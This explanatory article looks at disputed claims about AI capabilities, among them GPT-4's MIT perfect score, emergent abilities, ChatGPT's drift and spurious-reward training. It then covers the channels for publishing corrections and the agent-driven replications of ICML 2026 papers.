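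Apple's river-crossing prompt didn't give models the option of answering that a puzzle can't be solved. With that option, researchers could have counted how many models noticed that six pairs can't cross. The test would still need some solvable crossings, since a model that always answered "unsolvable" would otherwise get a perfect score. Models do sometimes call solvable puzzles impossible. For example, o4-mini declared a solvable crossing with five pairs "logically impossible". Zhong and colleagues ran a similar check by adding the option to the original, solvable tasks, and it lowered the models' scores only slightly.

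## How can the scoring create or hide an ability?

Even when every question in a test has an answer, the scoring can make a model look much better or worse than it is. In four disputes between 2022 and 2026, critics blamed the scoring for a surprising result. They objected to a model grading its own answers, rules that gave no credit for nearly correct answers, a test that a model could pass by always giving the same answer, and gains measured from a starting score that was too low.

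### A perfect score at MIT

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, June 2023) reported that GPT-4 could meet the requirements for MIT's degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The researchers had collected 4,550 questions from the problem sets and exams of 30 courses. On a test set of 288 questions, none of which relied on images, GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

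GPT-4 first answered each question without seeing any examples. GPT-4 also graded the answers against the official solutions, and it gave full marks to 90 percent. It then retried the other questions with solved examples in the prompt, then was asked to reason step by step, then to find the faults in its own answer, and finally to answer as one expert or another. A question counted as solved once any attempt earned full marks, so the score could only go up. It rose to 93, 95, 97 and then 100 percent.

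Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three MIT students about to enter their final year, read the paper on 16 June and within two hours suspected a problem with the dataset. 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (2023), a Chinese news article that reprints some of the code, reports that they found about 4 percent of the test, at least ten questions, impossible to answer. One was a variation on "problem 2" but did not include problem 2, and another was a statement with no question. A perfect score on such a test is itself evidence of a fault in the prompts or the grading.

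The prompts did contain answers. A program had chosen the solved examples by looking for similar questions in the same collection, which held many near copies. The test set alone had 14 duplicates. The students measured how much text each question shared with its examples and found that many questions overlapped almost completely, so those prompts gave GPT-4 the official solution.

The retries also gave away information, because the program used the official solution to decide whether to ask again. One of the follow-up prompts told the model that its previous answer was incorrect. The published code allowed up to 15 attempts per question. About 16 percent of the test was multiple choice, and random guessing among four options finds the right one within 15 tries 98.7 percent of the time.

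Retries also magnify a grader's mistakes. If a grader passes one wrong answer in ten, and its mistakes are independent, a model that can't solve a question still has a 79 percent chance of passing it within 15 attempts. This may be how questions without an answer came to count as solved.

GPT-4's leniency as a grader is harder to judge. The students ran the first stage again and had people grade 96 of the answers. About 58 percent were correct and 32 percent incorrect, and the rest were mostly correct or belonged to invalid questions. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives 62.5 percent as correct, which would be 60 of the 96 and may include some of the mostly correct answers. Chowdhuri and colleagues warned that the grading was unfinished and that volunteers had done part of it. For leniency alone to raise the score from 58 to 90 percent, GPT-4 would have had to pass about three-quarters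 of the answers that weren't fully correct. That is a large share, so differences between the two runs may explain some of the gap.

The original paper contains another hint that the grading was lenient. Across the whole collection, GPT-4 scored 81 percent on multiple-choice questions, where a grader has almost no discretion, and 91 percent on open questions when it graded its own answers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the open questions were easier, but a lenient grader would produce the same pattern.

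On 24 June three of the paper's MIT co-authors said in a statement, quoted by Wccftech (2023), that Iddo Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many of his co-authors and after hearing about problems that needed correcting. Drori withdrew it the same day. The withdrawal note mentions a lack of permission to release the data and does not mention the scoring.

Nothing now supports the perfect score, so that part of the dispute is settled. The statement ended with the line "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree", which is a stronger claim than the students made. They objected to the method and left open whether a language model could pass the courses. A partial regrade of one test set isn't enough to answer that question either.

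### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers have argued for much longer about whether large models gain abilities that smaller ones lack. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. They listed more than twenty examples. On sums with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, and scores jumped at 13 billion. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion.

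They also described a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance. People who work on AI safety care about this question because, if abilities really do appear this suddenly, a dangerous one could appear without warning.

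Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of the jumps. Suppose a model earns a point on a sum only if it gets all five digits of the answer right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, it earns the point with probability p^5, by the multiplication rule from the Tower of Hanoi dispute.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of right digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
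|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 77% |

Between the last two rows, the model's accuracy per digit rises by only 15 points, but its score rises by about 45. The rule assumes that digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that real digits aren't, but the approximation gave curves that looked like the published ones.

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each digit right a quarter of the time gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero nine times out of ten and look as if it cannot add.

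They checked this by having four GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing scoring, the familiar jump appeared. Then they scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to change for each answer to be correct. By that measure, the models improved steadily with size. When they tested more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

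For other models, they had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the stored answer exactly, and the other gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests used those two rules. Better evidence comes from image models, where nobody had reported such jumps. The researchers deliberately produced some by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

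Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models improved on a smoother measure while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer entirely right.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, instead of by size. On MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The same happened on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The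 threshold remained when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can change by small amounts.

The two teams disagree about another smooth measure, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities (lower is better). When Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to LaMDA, the jumps disappeared. Du and colleagues also saw the Brier score improve before the threshold, but did not accept that this always means progress on the task. Arithmetic supports them, because a model can improve its score by becoming less overconfident without getting better at finding the answer. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, while one that spreads its confidence evenly gets 0.75.

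Their results support only half of the original idea, though. Some abilities do seem impossible to predict from weaker models' scores, but on these tests the scores climb gradually after the threshold instead of jumping all at once.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models of the same kind trained from different random starting points. On addition problems with longer numbers than the models had trained on, the results fell into a good group and a bad group. The two groups remained under a continuous score, the error on the worst token in each answer, so a pass mark can't have caused the split. This score is still strict, though, because one bad token determines the result for the whole answer.

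In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on how models work internally, concluded that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not others. It did not settle which of the others reflect a real change inside the model. Some of its evidence comes from following one model through training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared small and large models.

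Some of the disagreement is over the word "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under a pass-or-fail score and gradual under a finer one. The answer depends on what the score is for. Someone who needs a sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct, so exact matching measures what that person cares about. The finer score is better for predicting what the next model will do.

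### Was ChatGPT getting worse?

In the summer of 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognizing prime numbers and at writing code that a computer could run directly. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to both tests. They saw a change in behavior but no loss of capability.

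Their objection to the first test was that all the numbers in it were prime. A model that says "prime" every time gets 100 percent on such a test, and a model that says "not prime" every time gets zero, although neither can tell the difference. In general, if a share s of a model's answers are "prime" whatever the number, and a share q of the numbers really are prime, its accuracy is

A = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

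When q is 1, the accuracy equals s, so the test measures only how often the model says "prime". When q is one half, the accuracy is 50 percent for every value of s, so favoring one answer doesn't raise the score. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4 had mostly switched from favoring one answer to favoring the other.

The code test had a different fault. By June, GPT-4 had started putting its code inside marks that make a chat window display it as code. The scorer tried to run the whole reply, marks included, so it rejected programs that would have worked without them.

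Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers to the test. GPT-4 still did worse in June than in March, and a switch from always giving one answer to always giving the other can't explain that. They attributed part of the drop to the model no longer writing out its steps when the prompt asked for them. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the newer version needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability. Both sides therefore agree that GPT-4's behavior changed, but the tests don't show that it permanently lost an ability.

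The new formatting could still break a product that ran GPT-4's code directly. A company with such a product would have needed to know about the June change, regardless of what the model could do.

Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar problem in a study that reported a liberal bias in ChatGPT. The study used multiple-choice questions and another trick in the prompt to push the model to give an opinion. Such a test can make a model state a political position that it would not have taken in an ordinary conversation.

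### Gains measured from too low a start

A correct score can still mislead if researchers compare it with the wrong one. In 2025, several widely shared papers reported that reinforcement learning could improve a model's mathematics with surprisingly little to learn from. In this kind of training, a program rewards some of the model's answers, which makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 28.8 points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding incorrect answers by 24.6.

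Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven such papers and found that most had understated how well the models did before training. For example, *Spurious Rewards* gave a starting score of about 49 percent, while *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which retested many models under standard conditions, measured 64.3 percent for the same model. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested properly.

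| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Gain from a start of 64.3% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Random answers | 21.4 | about 6 |
| The right answer format | 16.4 | about 1 |

The last column has a weakness, because it takes the difference between scores from two different test setups. A better setup might have raised the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues couldn't check this by testing both models in the same way, because as far as they knew the trained models weren't public. So we can't tell from the reported figures how large the gains were, and the table doesn't show that they were small.

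The likely causes are that the original model may have put its answer where the scoring program didn't check, reached a limit on output length, or been run at a sampling temperature its developers don't recommend. Training then teaches the model to fit the test, so its score rises even though its mathematics has not improved. The last row of the table fits this explanation. Rewarding only the format raised the score by 16.4 points, close to the 15-point gap between the two starting scores.

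Other papers in this area used tests so small that chance could account for much of the gain. The AIME, a popular choice, has 30 questions per year, so each question is worth 3.3 points. If a model solves a proportion p of the problems of a certain kind, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 30, the standard error is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. A model that can solve half of all such problems will score between 32 and 68 percent on most sets of 30. The standard error falls to 2.2 points with 500 questions and to one point with 2,500.

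Comparing two models on the same 30 questions removes some of this noise, since only the questions on which they differ matter. But there may be very few of those. Suppose a model solves 15 questions before training, and the same 15 plus three more after. That gain of 10 percentage points rests on three questions. If training had no effect and each of the three was equally likely to favor either version of the model, all three would favor the trained version one time in eight.

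*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that scores also depend on the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), the wording of the prompt, and the hardware and software that run the model. Running a test many times and averaging the results reduces the effect of the seed, but not the effect of which questions were chosen, because every run uses the same 30 questions.

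The gains in *Spurious Rewards* were around 20 points on a 500-question test, which is too large to be sampling error. If a low starting score doesn't explain all of the gain from random rewards either, something in the training must have helped. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm was responsible. They used GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, to train a model to choose between two options with the same average reward. The training should not have favored either option, but the model drifted toward whichever one it had chosen more often at the start. A model that usually gets a problem right could improve this way even when the rewards carry no information, because the training would make it give its usual answer more consistently.

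This would also help explain why the trick works only on some models. *Spurious Rewards* itself reports that rewards that worked for Qwen often did nothing for two other families of models, Llama 3 and OLMo 2. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute such conflicting results to how well the model already suits the task. If so, random rewards can bring out mathematics that a model has already learned, but there is little reason to think they teach it anything new. None of this counts against reinforcement learning with correct rewards, which produced the largest gain in the table from either starting point.

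### Checks that would have caught these faults

Grading a few of the answers by hand would have exposed the problem with the MIT result in an afternoon. If a third of the answers that GPT-4 marked correct were wrong, a random sample of 20 of them would include at least one wrong answer more than 99.9 percent of the time. If people check a random sample of 50 and find no mistakes, the share of wrong answers among all those marked correct is probably below 6 percent. Running Chowdhuri and colleagues' overlap script would have found the leaked solutions, and reporting the first-attempt score separately would have shown how much the retries added.

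Testers can also check the scoring program by giving it answers whose correct score they already know, such as an empty reply, the same reply to every question, or a correct reply in an unusual format. These checks take minutes. Always answering "prime" would have scored 100 percent on the prime-number test, and a working program with formatting marks around it would have failed the code test.

The easiest way to check a sudden jump is to save the models' outputs and rescore them with a rule that gives partial credit. If the jump disappears, the scoring probably caused it, although the Brier score shows that a smooth curve needs checking too. Weak models also need longer tests. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right should get about five right out of 5,000, which is enough to show that its ability isn't zero.

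The reinforcement learning papers needed a fair test of the original model, before training. Its score should roughly match the one its developers published for the same questions. If it is 15 points lower, researchers should check the test setup first. Chandak and colleagues also argue that training should at least beat putting a few solved examples in the original model's prompt, which takes almost no effort. They ask researchers to release the trained models and the individual answers behind each score, so that others can grade the model before and after training with the same program.

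## Where can a correction be published, and who sees it?

A researcher who finds a fault in a published test can write a post about it the same day or submit a paper for peer review. The choice affects who checks the criticism, whether the original authors have to answer it, and whether readers of the original hear about it.

### The existing channels

Criticism often starts in posts, threads and blogs, as the objections to Apple's puzzles did, and some of it never appears anywhere else. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how machine learning should correct its mistakes, describes one such case. A researcher noticed that a new optimizer, an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training, had been compared with a badly tuned version of the standard one. The researcher thought the field would not value a publication about this, and recorded the finding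 only on Twitter.

Readers can miss a correction even when it comes from one of the original authors. The paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible, but a reader has to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

Critics can also post comment papers on arXiv, as Lawsen did in reply to Apple. Under arXiv's *Policies for specific content types*, a "comments-on" paper doesn't have to be a complete paper. It must give the original's arXiv number in its title or comments field, and the original authors may post a reply. Moderators screen both but don't referee them. The arXiv number doesn't help readers of the original find the comment. A critic also can't have a paper removed for being wrong, because arXiv considers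 removal requests only when the submitter had no legal right to license the work.

In 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The Decoder reported that arXiv was responding to a flood of such papers, many written with AI, and would probably reject any submitted without proof of acceptance. The rule doesn't mention comment papers, which arXiv's policies already treated as a separate type in April 2025. So arXiv should still accept a comment that recalculates a limit or reruns a test. A comment that mainly argues, for example that a puzzle doesn't measure reasoning, is more likely to be rejected, because a moderator could class it as a position paper.

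Some conferences handle submissions and reviews on a website called OpenReview, and one of the largest, ICLR, lets the public comment there while a paper is under review. These comments appear beside the paper, where readers are more likely to find them, but they have little influence. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues write that he showed contradictory evidence had been deliberately left out of a 2025 ICLR submission. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, rejected the submission, but the conference overruled the area chair and selected the paper for a Spotlight, a mark of distinction. This is Schaeffer's own side of the story, and he and his colleagues acknowledge that such anecdotes probably have another.

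Journals have more formal procedures. They can publish errata and force retractions, and many have a standard way to submit critical comments. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which reviews papers openly and all year round, invites reproducibility studies and gives accepted ones a special certification. But machine learning researchers much prefer to publish at conferences, and a critique in a less prominent venue may get little attention. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", a critique in the online journal Distill that has 2 percent as many citations as the paper it answered.

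That figure probably makes the critique look more neglected than it was. Many people cite a well-known paper for its methods or as background, so they have no reason to cite a criticism of one of its claims. A better measure would be how many later papers repeat the disputed claim without mentioning the objection.

| Channel | Who checks the criticism? | Must the original authors answer? | Will readers of the original find it? |
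|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, threads and blogs | Nobody | No | Only by following the discussion or searching |
| arXiv comment paper | Moderators, who don't referee it | No, but they may post a reply | Perhaps, if they search for the original's number |
| Public comment on OpenReview | No independent expert | No | Yes, if they open the review page |
| Paper in TMLR | Reviewers | No | Through citations or a search |
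| Paper in a conference's main track | Reviewers | No | Through citations or a search |
| NeurIPS 2026 reproducibility track | TMLR's reviewers | No | As with TMLR, or at the conference |
| Track proposed by Schaeffer and colleagues | Reviewers using special criteria | No, but reviewers would check that they had the chance | Yes, through a link from the original |

None of the existing channels changes the original paper. Its authors can revise it, and everyone who opens the latest version will see the revision. Apple's researchers revised their paper in November 2025, but doing so also let them decide which objections to answer and how to describe them.

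### The case for a track of refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want the major conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They point out that the conferences have no editorial boards that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no way for other researchers to attach a correction. The organizers also can't force authors to withdraw a paper, and authors rarely do so voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake.

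Schaeffer and colleagues think better reviewing is an impractical remedy for flawed papers. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, but finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters can take much longer. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold increase in less than a decade, and the number of qualified reviewers has grown far more slowly. A critic working after publication can spend as long as necessary on one paper.

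Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name "Refutations and Critiques" over "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. Their main example is model collapse, the idea that generative models will get rapidly worse as developers train them on the output of earlier models. Papers in *Nature* and elsewhere reported this decline, and their conclusion follows from their assumptions. But the researchers trained each new model only on the output of the one before it, which Schaeffer and colleagues compare to throwing away the internet and training GPT-5 only on text from GPT-4. Rerunning those experiments would only have confirmed the original numbers. When other researchers trained models on a mixture of real and generated data, they found little or no decline.

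Other papers make claims too vague to test. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, made this complaint about InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private. The InstaHide paper called the method private without defining the term, so no attack could count as breaking it. A critic can still point out the missing definition, although there is no result to replicate.

Some of the examples in the proposal come from people with a stake in the outcome. Several of its authors worked on the research that challenged model collapse, and one, Francesco Orabona, wrote the criticism of an award-winning 2023 paper that the proposal also cites. They know from experience how hard it can be to publish a critique, but we can't infer from that how often good critiques fail to get published. They acknowledge that peer-reviewed evidence on the question is scarce and that they rely partly on anecdotes.

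Reviewers in the new track would ask whether a critique was rigorous and constructive, whether it addressed a central part of the original work, and how influential that work was. They could also check that the original authors knew about the objections and had a chance to respond. The conference would link an accepted critique to the paper it criticized, much as a journal links an erratum. One precedent is the Datasets and Benchmarks track, which NeurIPS created in 2021 because its organizers thought researchers had too little incentive to publish such work.

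Schaeffer and colleagues wrote an example submission, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. It examines a 2025 ICLR paper on min-p sampling, a way of choosing a language model's next token. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's and picks at random from the rest. ICLR had selected the paper as an Oral, an honor it gives to a small share of submissions. Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined the evidence, ran more experiments with the paper's code, and concluded that the evidence did not support the paper's central claim.

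### Objections to the track

The main conference tracks already accept important critiques, which some people may see as a reason not to add a separate track. A 2021 paper that questioned years of reported progress in reinforcement learning won an award at NeurIPS. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers have a harder time in review, because a reviewer who doesn't care about the original paper is unlikely to care that it was wrong, and one with ties to its authors may be hostile. But a separate track would not remove either problem unless it also chose its reviewers differently.

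A track for criticism might also attract petty complaints, personal attacks or organized campaigns against well-known researchers. The proposed safeguards are the reviewing criteria and a right of reply. Reviewers would reject papers that only criticized minor details or complained about missing credit. That rule, if applied strictly, might exclude Orabona's criticism, which was largely that the award-winning method's main contribution had been known for eight years.

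Critics can be wrong too, and a mistaken refutation in a prestigious venue could do more harm than a mistaken post. One team reported that a proposed defense against adversarial attacks (small changes to an input that fool a model) was not robust, but later found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of discussion between critics and reviewers, with a special role for the original authors. Those authors are the most likely to spot a mistake in the critique, but they also have the most to gain from delaying it.

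The proposal does not address the extra work for reviewers. If there are already too few qualified reviewers for 27,000 submissions, a new track would add to the shortage. A critique also takes more work to judge than an ordinary paper, because the reviewer has to understand both the critique and the paper it criticizes. Limiting the track to critiques of influential work would help, as would the pilot that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend.

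### What NeurIPS did

In 2026 NeurIPS gave reproducibility studies an official track, a narrower step than the one proposed. It did this by absorbing the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which Joelle Pineau launched at ICLR in 2018. In the early years, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results, and some university courses built their teaching around the challenge. *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS's announcement of the track, explains that reproducibility work is hard to reward when reviewers look for novelty, since it offers no new method or record score.

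To present a study in the track at NeurIPS, authors must first submit it to TMLR, whose reviewers must accept it outright or with minor revisions. A committee from the challenge then checks that the study fits the track. This check is light because TMLR's reviewers have already assessed the science. The study counts as a TMLR publication and does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

In its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, NeurIPS invites papers that confirm, partly replicate or fail to replicate an earlier result, or that test whether a claim holds in new settings. The original paper must have appeared in a leading machine learning conference or journal in 2025 or later. "The Illusion of Thinking" qualifies because NeurIPS accepted it in 2025. The MIT paper that reported GPT-4's perfect score and the 2022 paper on emergent abilities do not qualify.

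Reproducibility must also be the "central focus" of a submission. Rerunning Apple's puzzles with newer models would easily meet this requirement, but accepting Apple's numbers and denying that they measure reasoning might not. That kind of criticism is a large part of what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to make room for. The call also doesn't provide for a response from the original authors or a link from their paper.

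The track has accepted at least one paper of the broader kind, "Min-p, Max Exaggeration". It went through TMLR and is one of the 16 papers that MLRC (2026) lists for the session in Sydney on 10 December, where it will receive an Outstanding Paper Award. So a critique of a prominent paper's conclusions can get in if the critics have also rerun its experiments. Few of the other 15 papers deal with what language models can do, although one tests the reliability of AI agents that use the web. There are also two pairs of papers in which each pair re-examines the same original work, so the track covers fewer originals than its size suggests.

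NeurIPS also now has authors choose a type of contribution, and reviewers judge the paper's novelty against that type instead of a single standard (Voss, 2026, *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*). The new system formally recognizes negative results, which could make it easier to publish a failed replication through the regular review process.

### What checklists leave unchecked

Conferences also try to prevent errors before publication. NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist covering, for example, whether they provide their code and describe their experiments fully. The accuracy of the answers depends on the authors' honesty and care, because volunteer reviewers rarely have time to read unfamiliar code.

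*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, won the reproducibility track's Best Paper Award. It tested how well published code supports the results in a random sample of 100 experimental papers from the 2025 conference. The team's system, AuditOwl, uses a language model to compare a paper's claims with its code, then tries to refute its own findings in a second pass. It could retrieve code for only 87 of the papers. In those, it reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. It found the code behind every result it traced for just 8 percent of papers.

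Eleven researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged two to be wrong and ten more to be trivial, so most of its findings deserve a look. The check didn't measure how many problems the system missed. A discrepancy also doesn't necessarily make a result false, since most came from incomplete code or from differences between the paper's description and what the program did.

The audit shows that a checklist doesn't guarantee complete code. Iversen and colleagues did not compare papers written with and without a checklist, so the audit doesn't show whether checklists help. Authors might have released even less code without one. A conference could make its checklist more useful by running a similar audit on each submission and letting authors correct their answers before review.

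### Replication by AI agents

AI agents have also made it possible to attempt replications in bulk. In summer 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing arXiv papers, invited people to have their agents reproduce the papers accepted at ICML, another large conference. Abubakar Abid of Hugging Face reported in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days, covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims.

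Each agent recorded its commands, code and results in a public logbook, with a page for each major claim. A language model called the Logbook Judge then read the logbook and gave a verdict on each claim. It confirmed at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers and every claim in 12 percent (266 papers). In 23 percent of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Many of the remaining claims were inconclusive because the agents lacked the original materials or had run only a small test.

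These percentages reflect the agents' work as much as the papers. A commenter who had rebuilt the rankings from the public data replied in detail to ProCreations, the participant in second place on the leaderboard. The commenter found 405 claims, across 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The judge had checked each logbook only against the evidence in that logbook.

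One of these claims was a mathematical statement about a range of values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested 2/3 in 60 cases and found the claim false there. Another participant's agent tested four values, none above 0.5, and dismissed a miss at 0.66 as slow convergence. The judge marked the claim falsified in the first logbook and verified in the second. The first test is much better evidence, because one sound counterexample refutes a general mathematical claim, however many other values agree with it.

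The scoring gave participants no reason to favor or attack a paper, because verified and falsified claims each earned two points. A small "toy" test earned one point, and an inconclusive result earned none. But the scoring did reward quantity. ProCreations had 352 logbooks on the leaderboard, more than 18 per day of the event, and nobody could have supervised that many experiments closely. Hugging Face promised in *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* that people would review the winners' logbooks before awarding the prizes, but most verdicts came from the automated judge alone.

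In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) sought a better standard for judging the agents by using problems that people had already reported on GitHub, where many researchers publish their code. If users complained that a file was missing or that a program gave different numbers from the paper, an agent examining the same paper and code should be able to find the fault too. According to a summary by oracore.dev, the agents found a problem related to the reported one about 90 percent of the time, but were less reliable at locating its exact source. The test measures how well agents find obstacles to replication, so an agent could pass it without reproducing any results. It also gives no credit for finding a real fault that no user has reported.

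Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) report that an automated judge's ratings of replication quality can match people's ratings. The judge grades each attempt against a rubric, a list of specific things a good replication of that paper should include. An agent could lose points for skipping the endpoint of a range if whoever or whatever wrote the rubric had thought to include it.

### How much a small rerun shows

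Most participants in the Hugging Face event worked on a small budget. The company gave 750 people $20 each in computing credit, or less than $7 for each paper examined, though participants could also spend their own money. SAI, a venture co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, attempted something closer to full replication of the 168 ICML papers chosen for oral presentation. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, gives a median cost of about $8,900 for a complete reproduction, with 17 papers costing more than $100,000.

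Spending more did not produce a higher success rate. SAI completed 105 reproductions but confirmed more than 80 percent of a paper's claims in only eight. Huxiu reports that common reasons for failure included missing files, code that would not run, public models that had since gone offline, and results that didn't match. A claim may still be true if a missing file prevents anyone from checking it, so the other 97 papers were not necessarily wrong.

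Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for participating agents, allowed a reduced setup only if the real one was unavailable or infeasible. Agents had to label the result "toy" and explain why they couldn't use the real one, so that small tests wouldn't pass as full ones. One collection on Hugging Face reported only that a claim "does not reproduce at reduced scale", leaving open whether it would reproduce at full scale.

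Some participants claimed more. In a logbook titled *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, an agent gave a model several attempts at each of ten problems, and the extra attempts solved none that the first had missed. The logbook calls this kind of test a "faithful" proxy for claims in papers about language models. But with only ten problems, the true share that only extra attempts would solve could be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so the test could have missed a large benefit.

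Typical improvements are much smaller than that. Suppose a paper reports that a new method raises accuracy from 60 to 65 percent, and an agent tests the old and new methods on 100 questions each. The standard error of the difference is about 6.8 points, so chance could easily hide the improvement or reverse it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real five-point gain, the agent would need around 1,500 questions for each method, or fewer if it used the same questions for both. Failing to replicate the gain on 100 questions is therefore very weak evidence against the paper.

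Changing the model is a bigger problem for disputes over what AI can do. The guide allowed agents to replace a paper's model with a similar open one, without calling the result a toy, as long as the model wasn't the paper's main contribution. That makes sense for a paper that introduces a training method meant to work on many models. But if the finding is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails at eight disks, testing a different model can't confirm or refute it, though it can show whether the failure is more general.

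Small reruns are most useful for faults that don't depend on scale, because they can expose these as well as large reruns can. Abid reports confirmed cases of a flawed theorem, a training formula that differed from the one in the program, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes inputs the same length. Agents still make mistakes about such faults, and reviewers disproved some of the claimed falsifications. But several authors confirmed what the agents had found and began to correct their papers, so readers of those papers should see the corrections without looking for a logbook.

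## How long does a dispute last, and how long does a finding stay true?

Critics can object to a paper within hours of its release, but its authors may take weeks to respond, and reviewers usually take months. Companies keep releasing new models in the meantime, so a finding about what AI can do may stop being true before researchers agree on whether it was true when it was published.

### Five disputes by date

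No published study appears to have measured how long disputes over AI capabilities take to resolve, but the dates of some well-known cases give a rough idea.

| Claim | Date of the claim | First objection | First new experiment by a critic | First concession or revision | Reviewed publication of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models collapse on large puzzles | 7 June 2025 | By 10 June 2025 | 10 June 2025 (a very small trial) | 18 July 2025 (first revision) | 20 November 2025 (conference version) |
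| GPT-4 can meet MIT's degree requirements | June 2023 | 16 June 2023 | June 2023 | 24 June 2023 (withdrawal) | None |
| GPT-4 got worse between March and June 2023 | July 2023 | July 2023 | July 2023 | Later in 2023 (non-prime numbers added to the test) | 2024 |
| Large models gain some abilities suddenly | June 2022 | April 2023 | April 2023 | The original paper already warned about exact matching | August 2022 |
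| SWE-Bench Pro is a good replacement for SWE-bench Verified | 23 February 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 (withdrawal) | None |

Critics objected to the first three claims within days. Lawsen's comment on "The Illusion of Thinking" came three days after the preprint. Apple's first revision came after 41 days, and the reviewed conference version after 166. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, so the reviewed version described models that newer ones had already overtaken.

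How long it takes one side to concede seems to depend on the kind of fault. Nobody could defend the MIT paper's perfect score on a test with leaked answers, and the paper was taken down eight days after the students first read it. The dispute over sudden abilities is partly about which score to use, and it is still going after more than four years.

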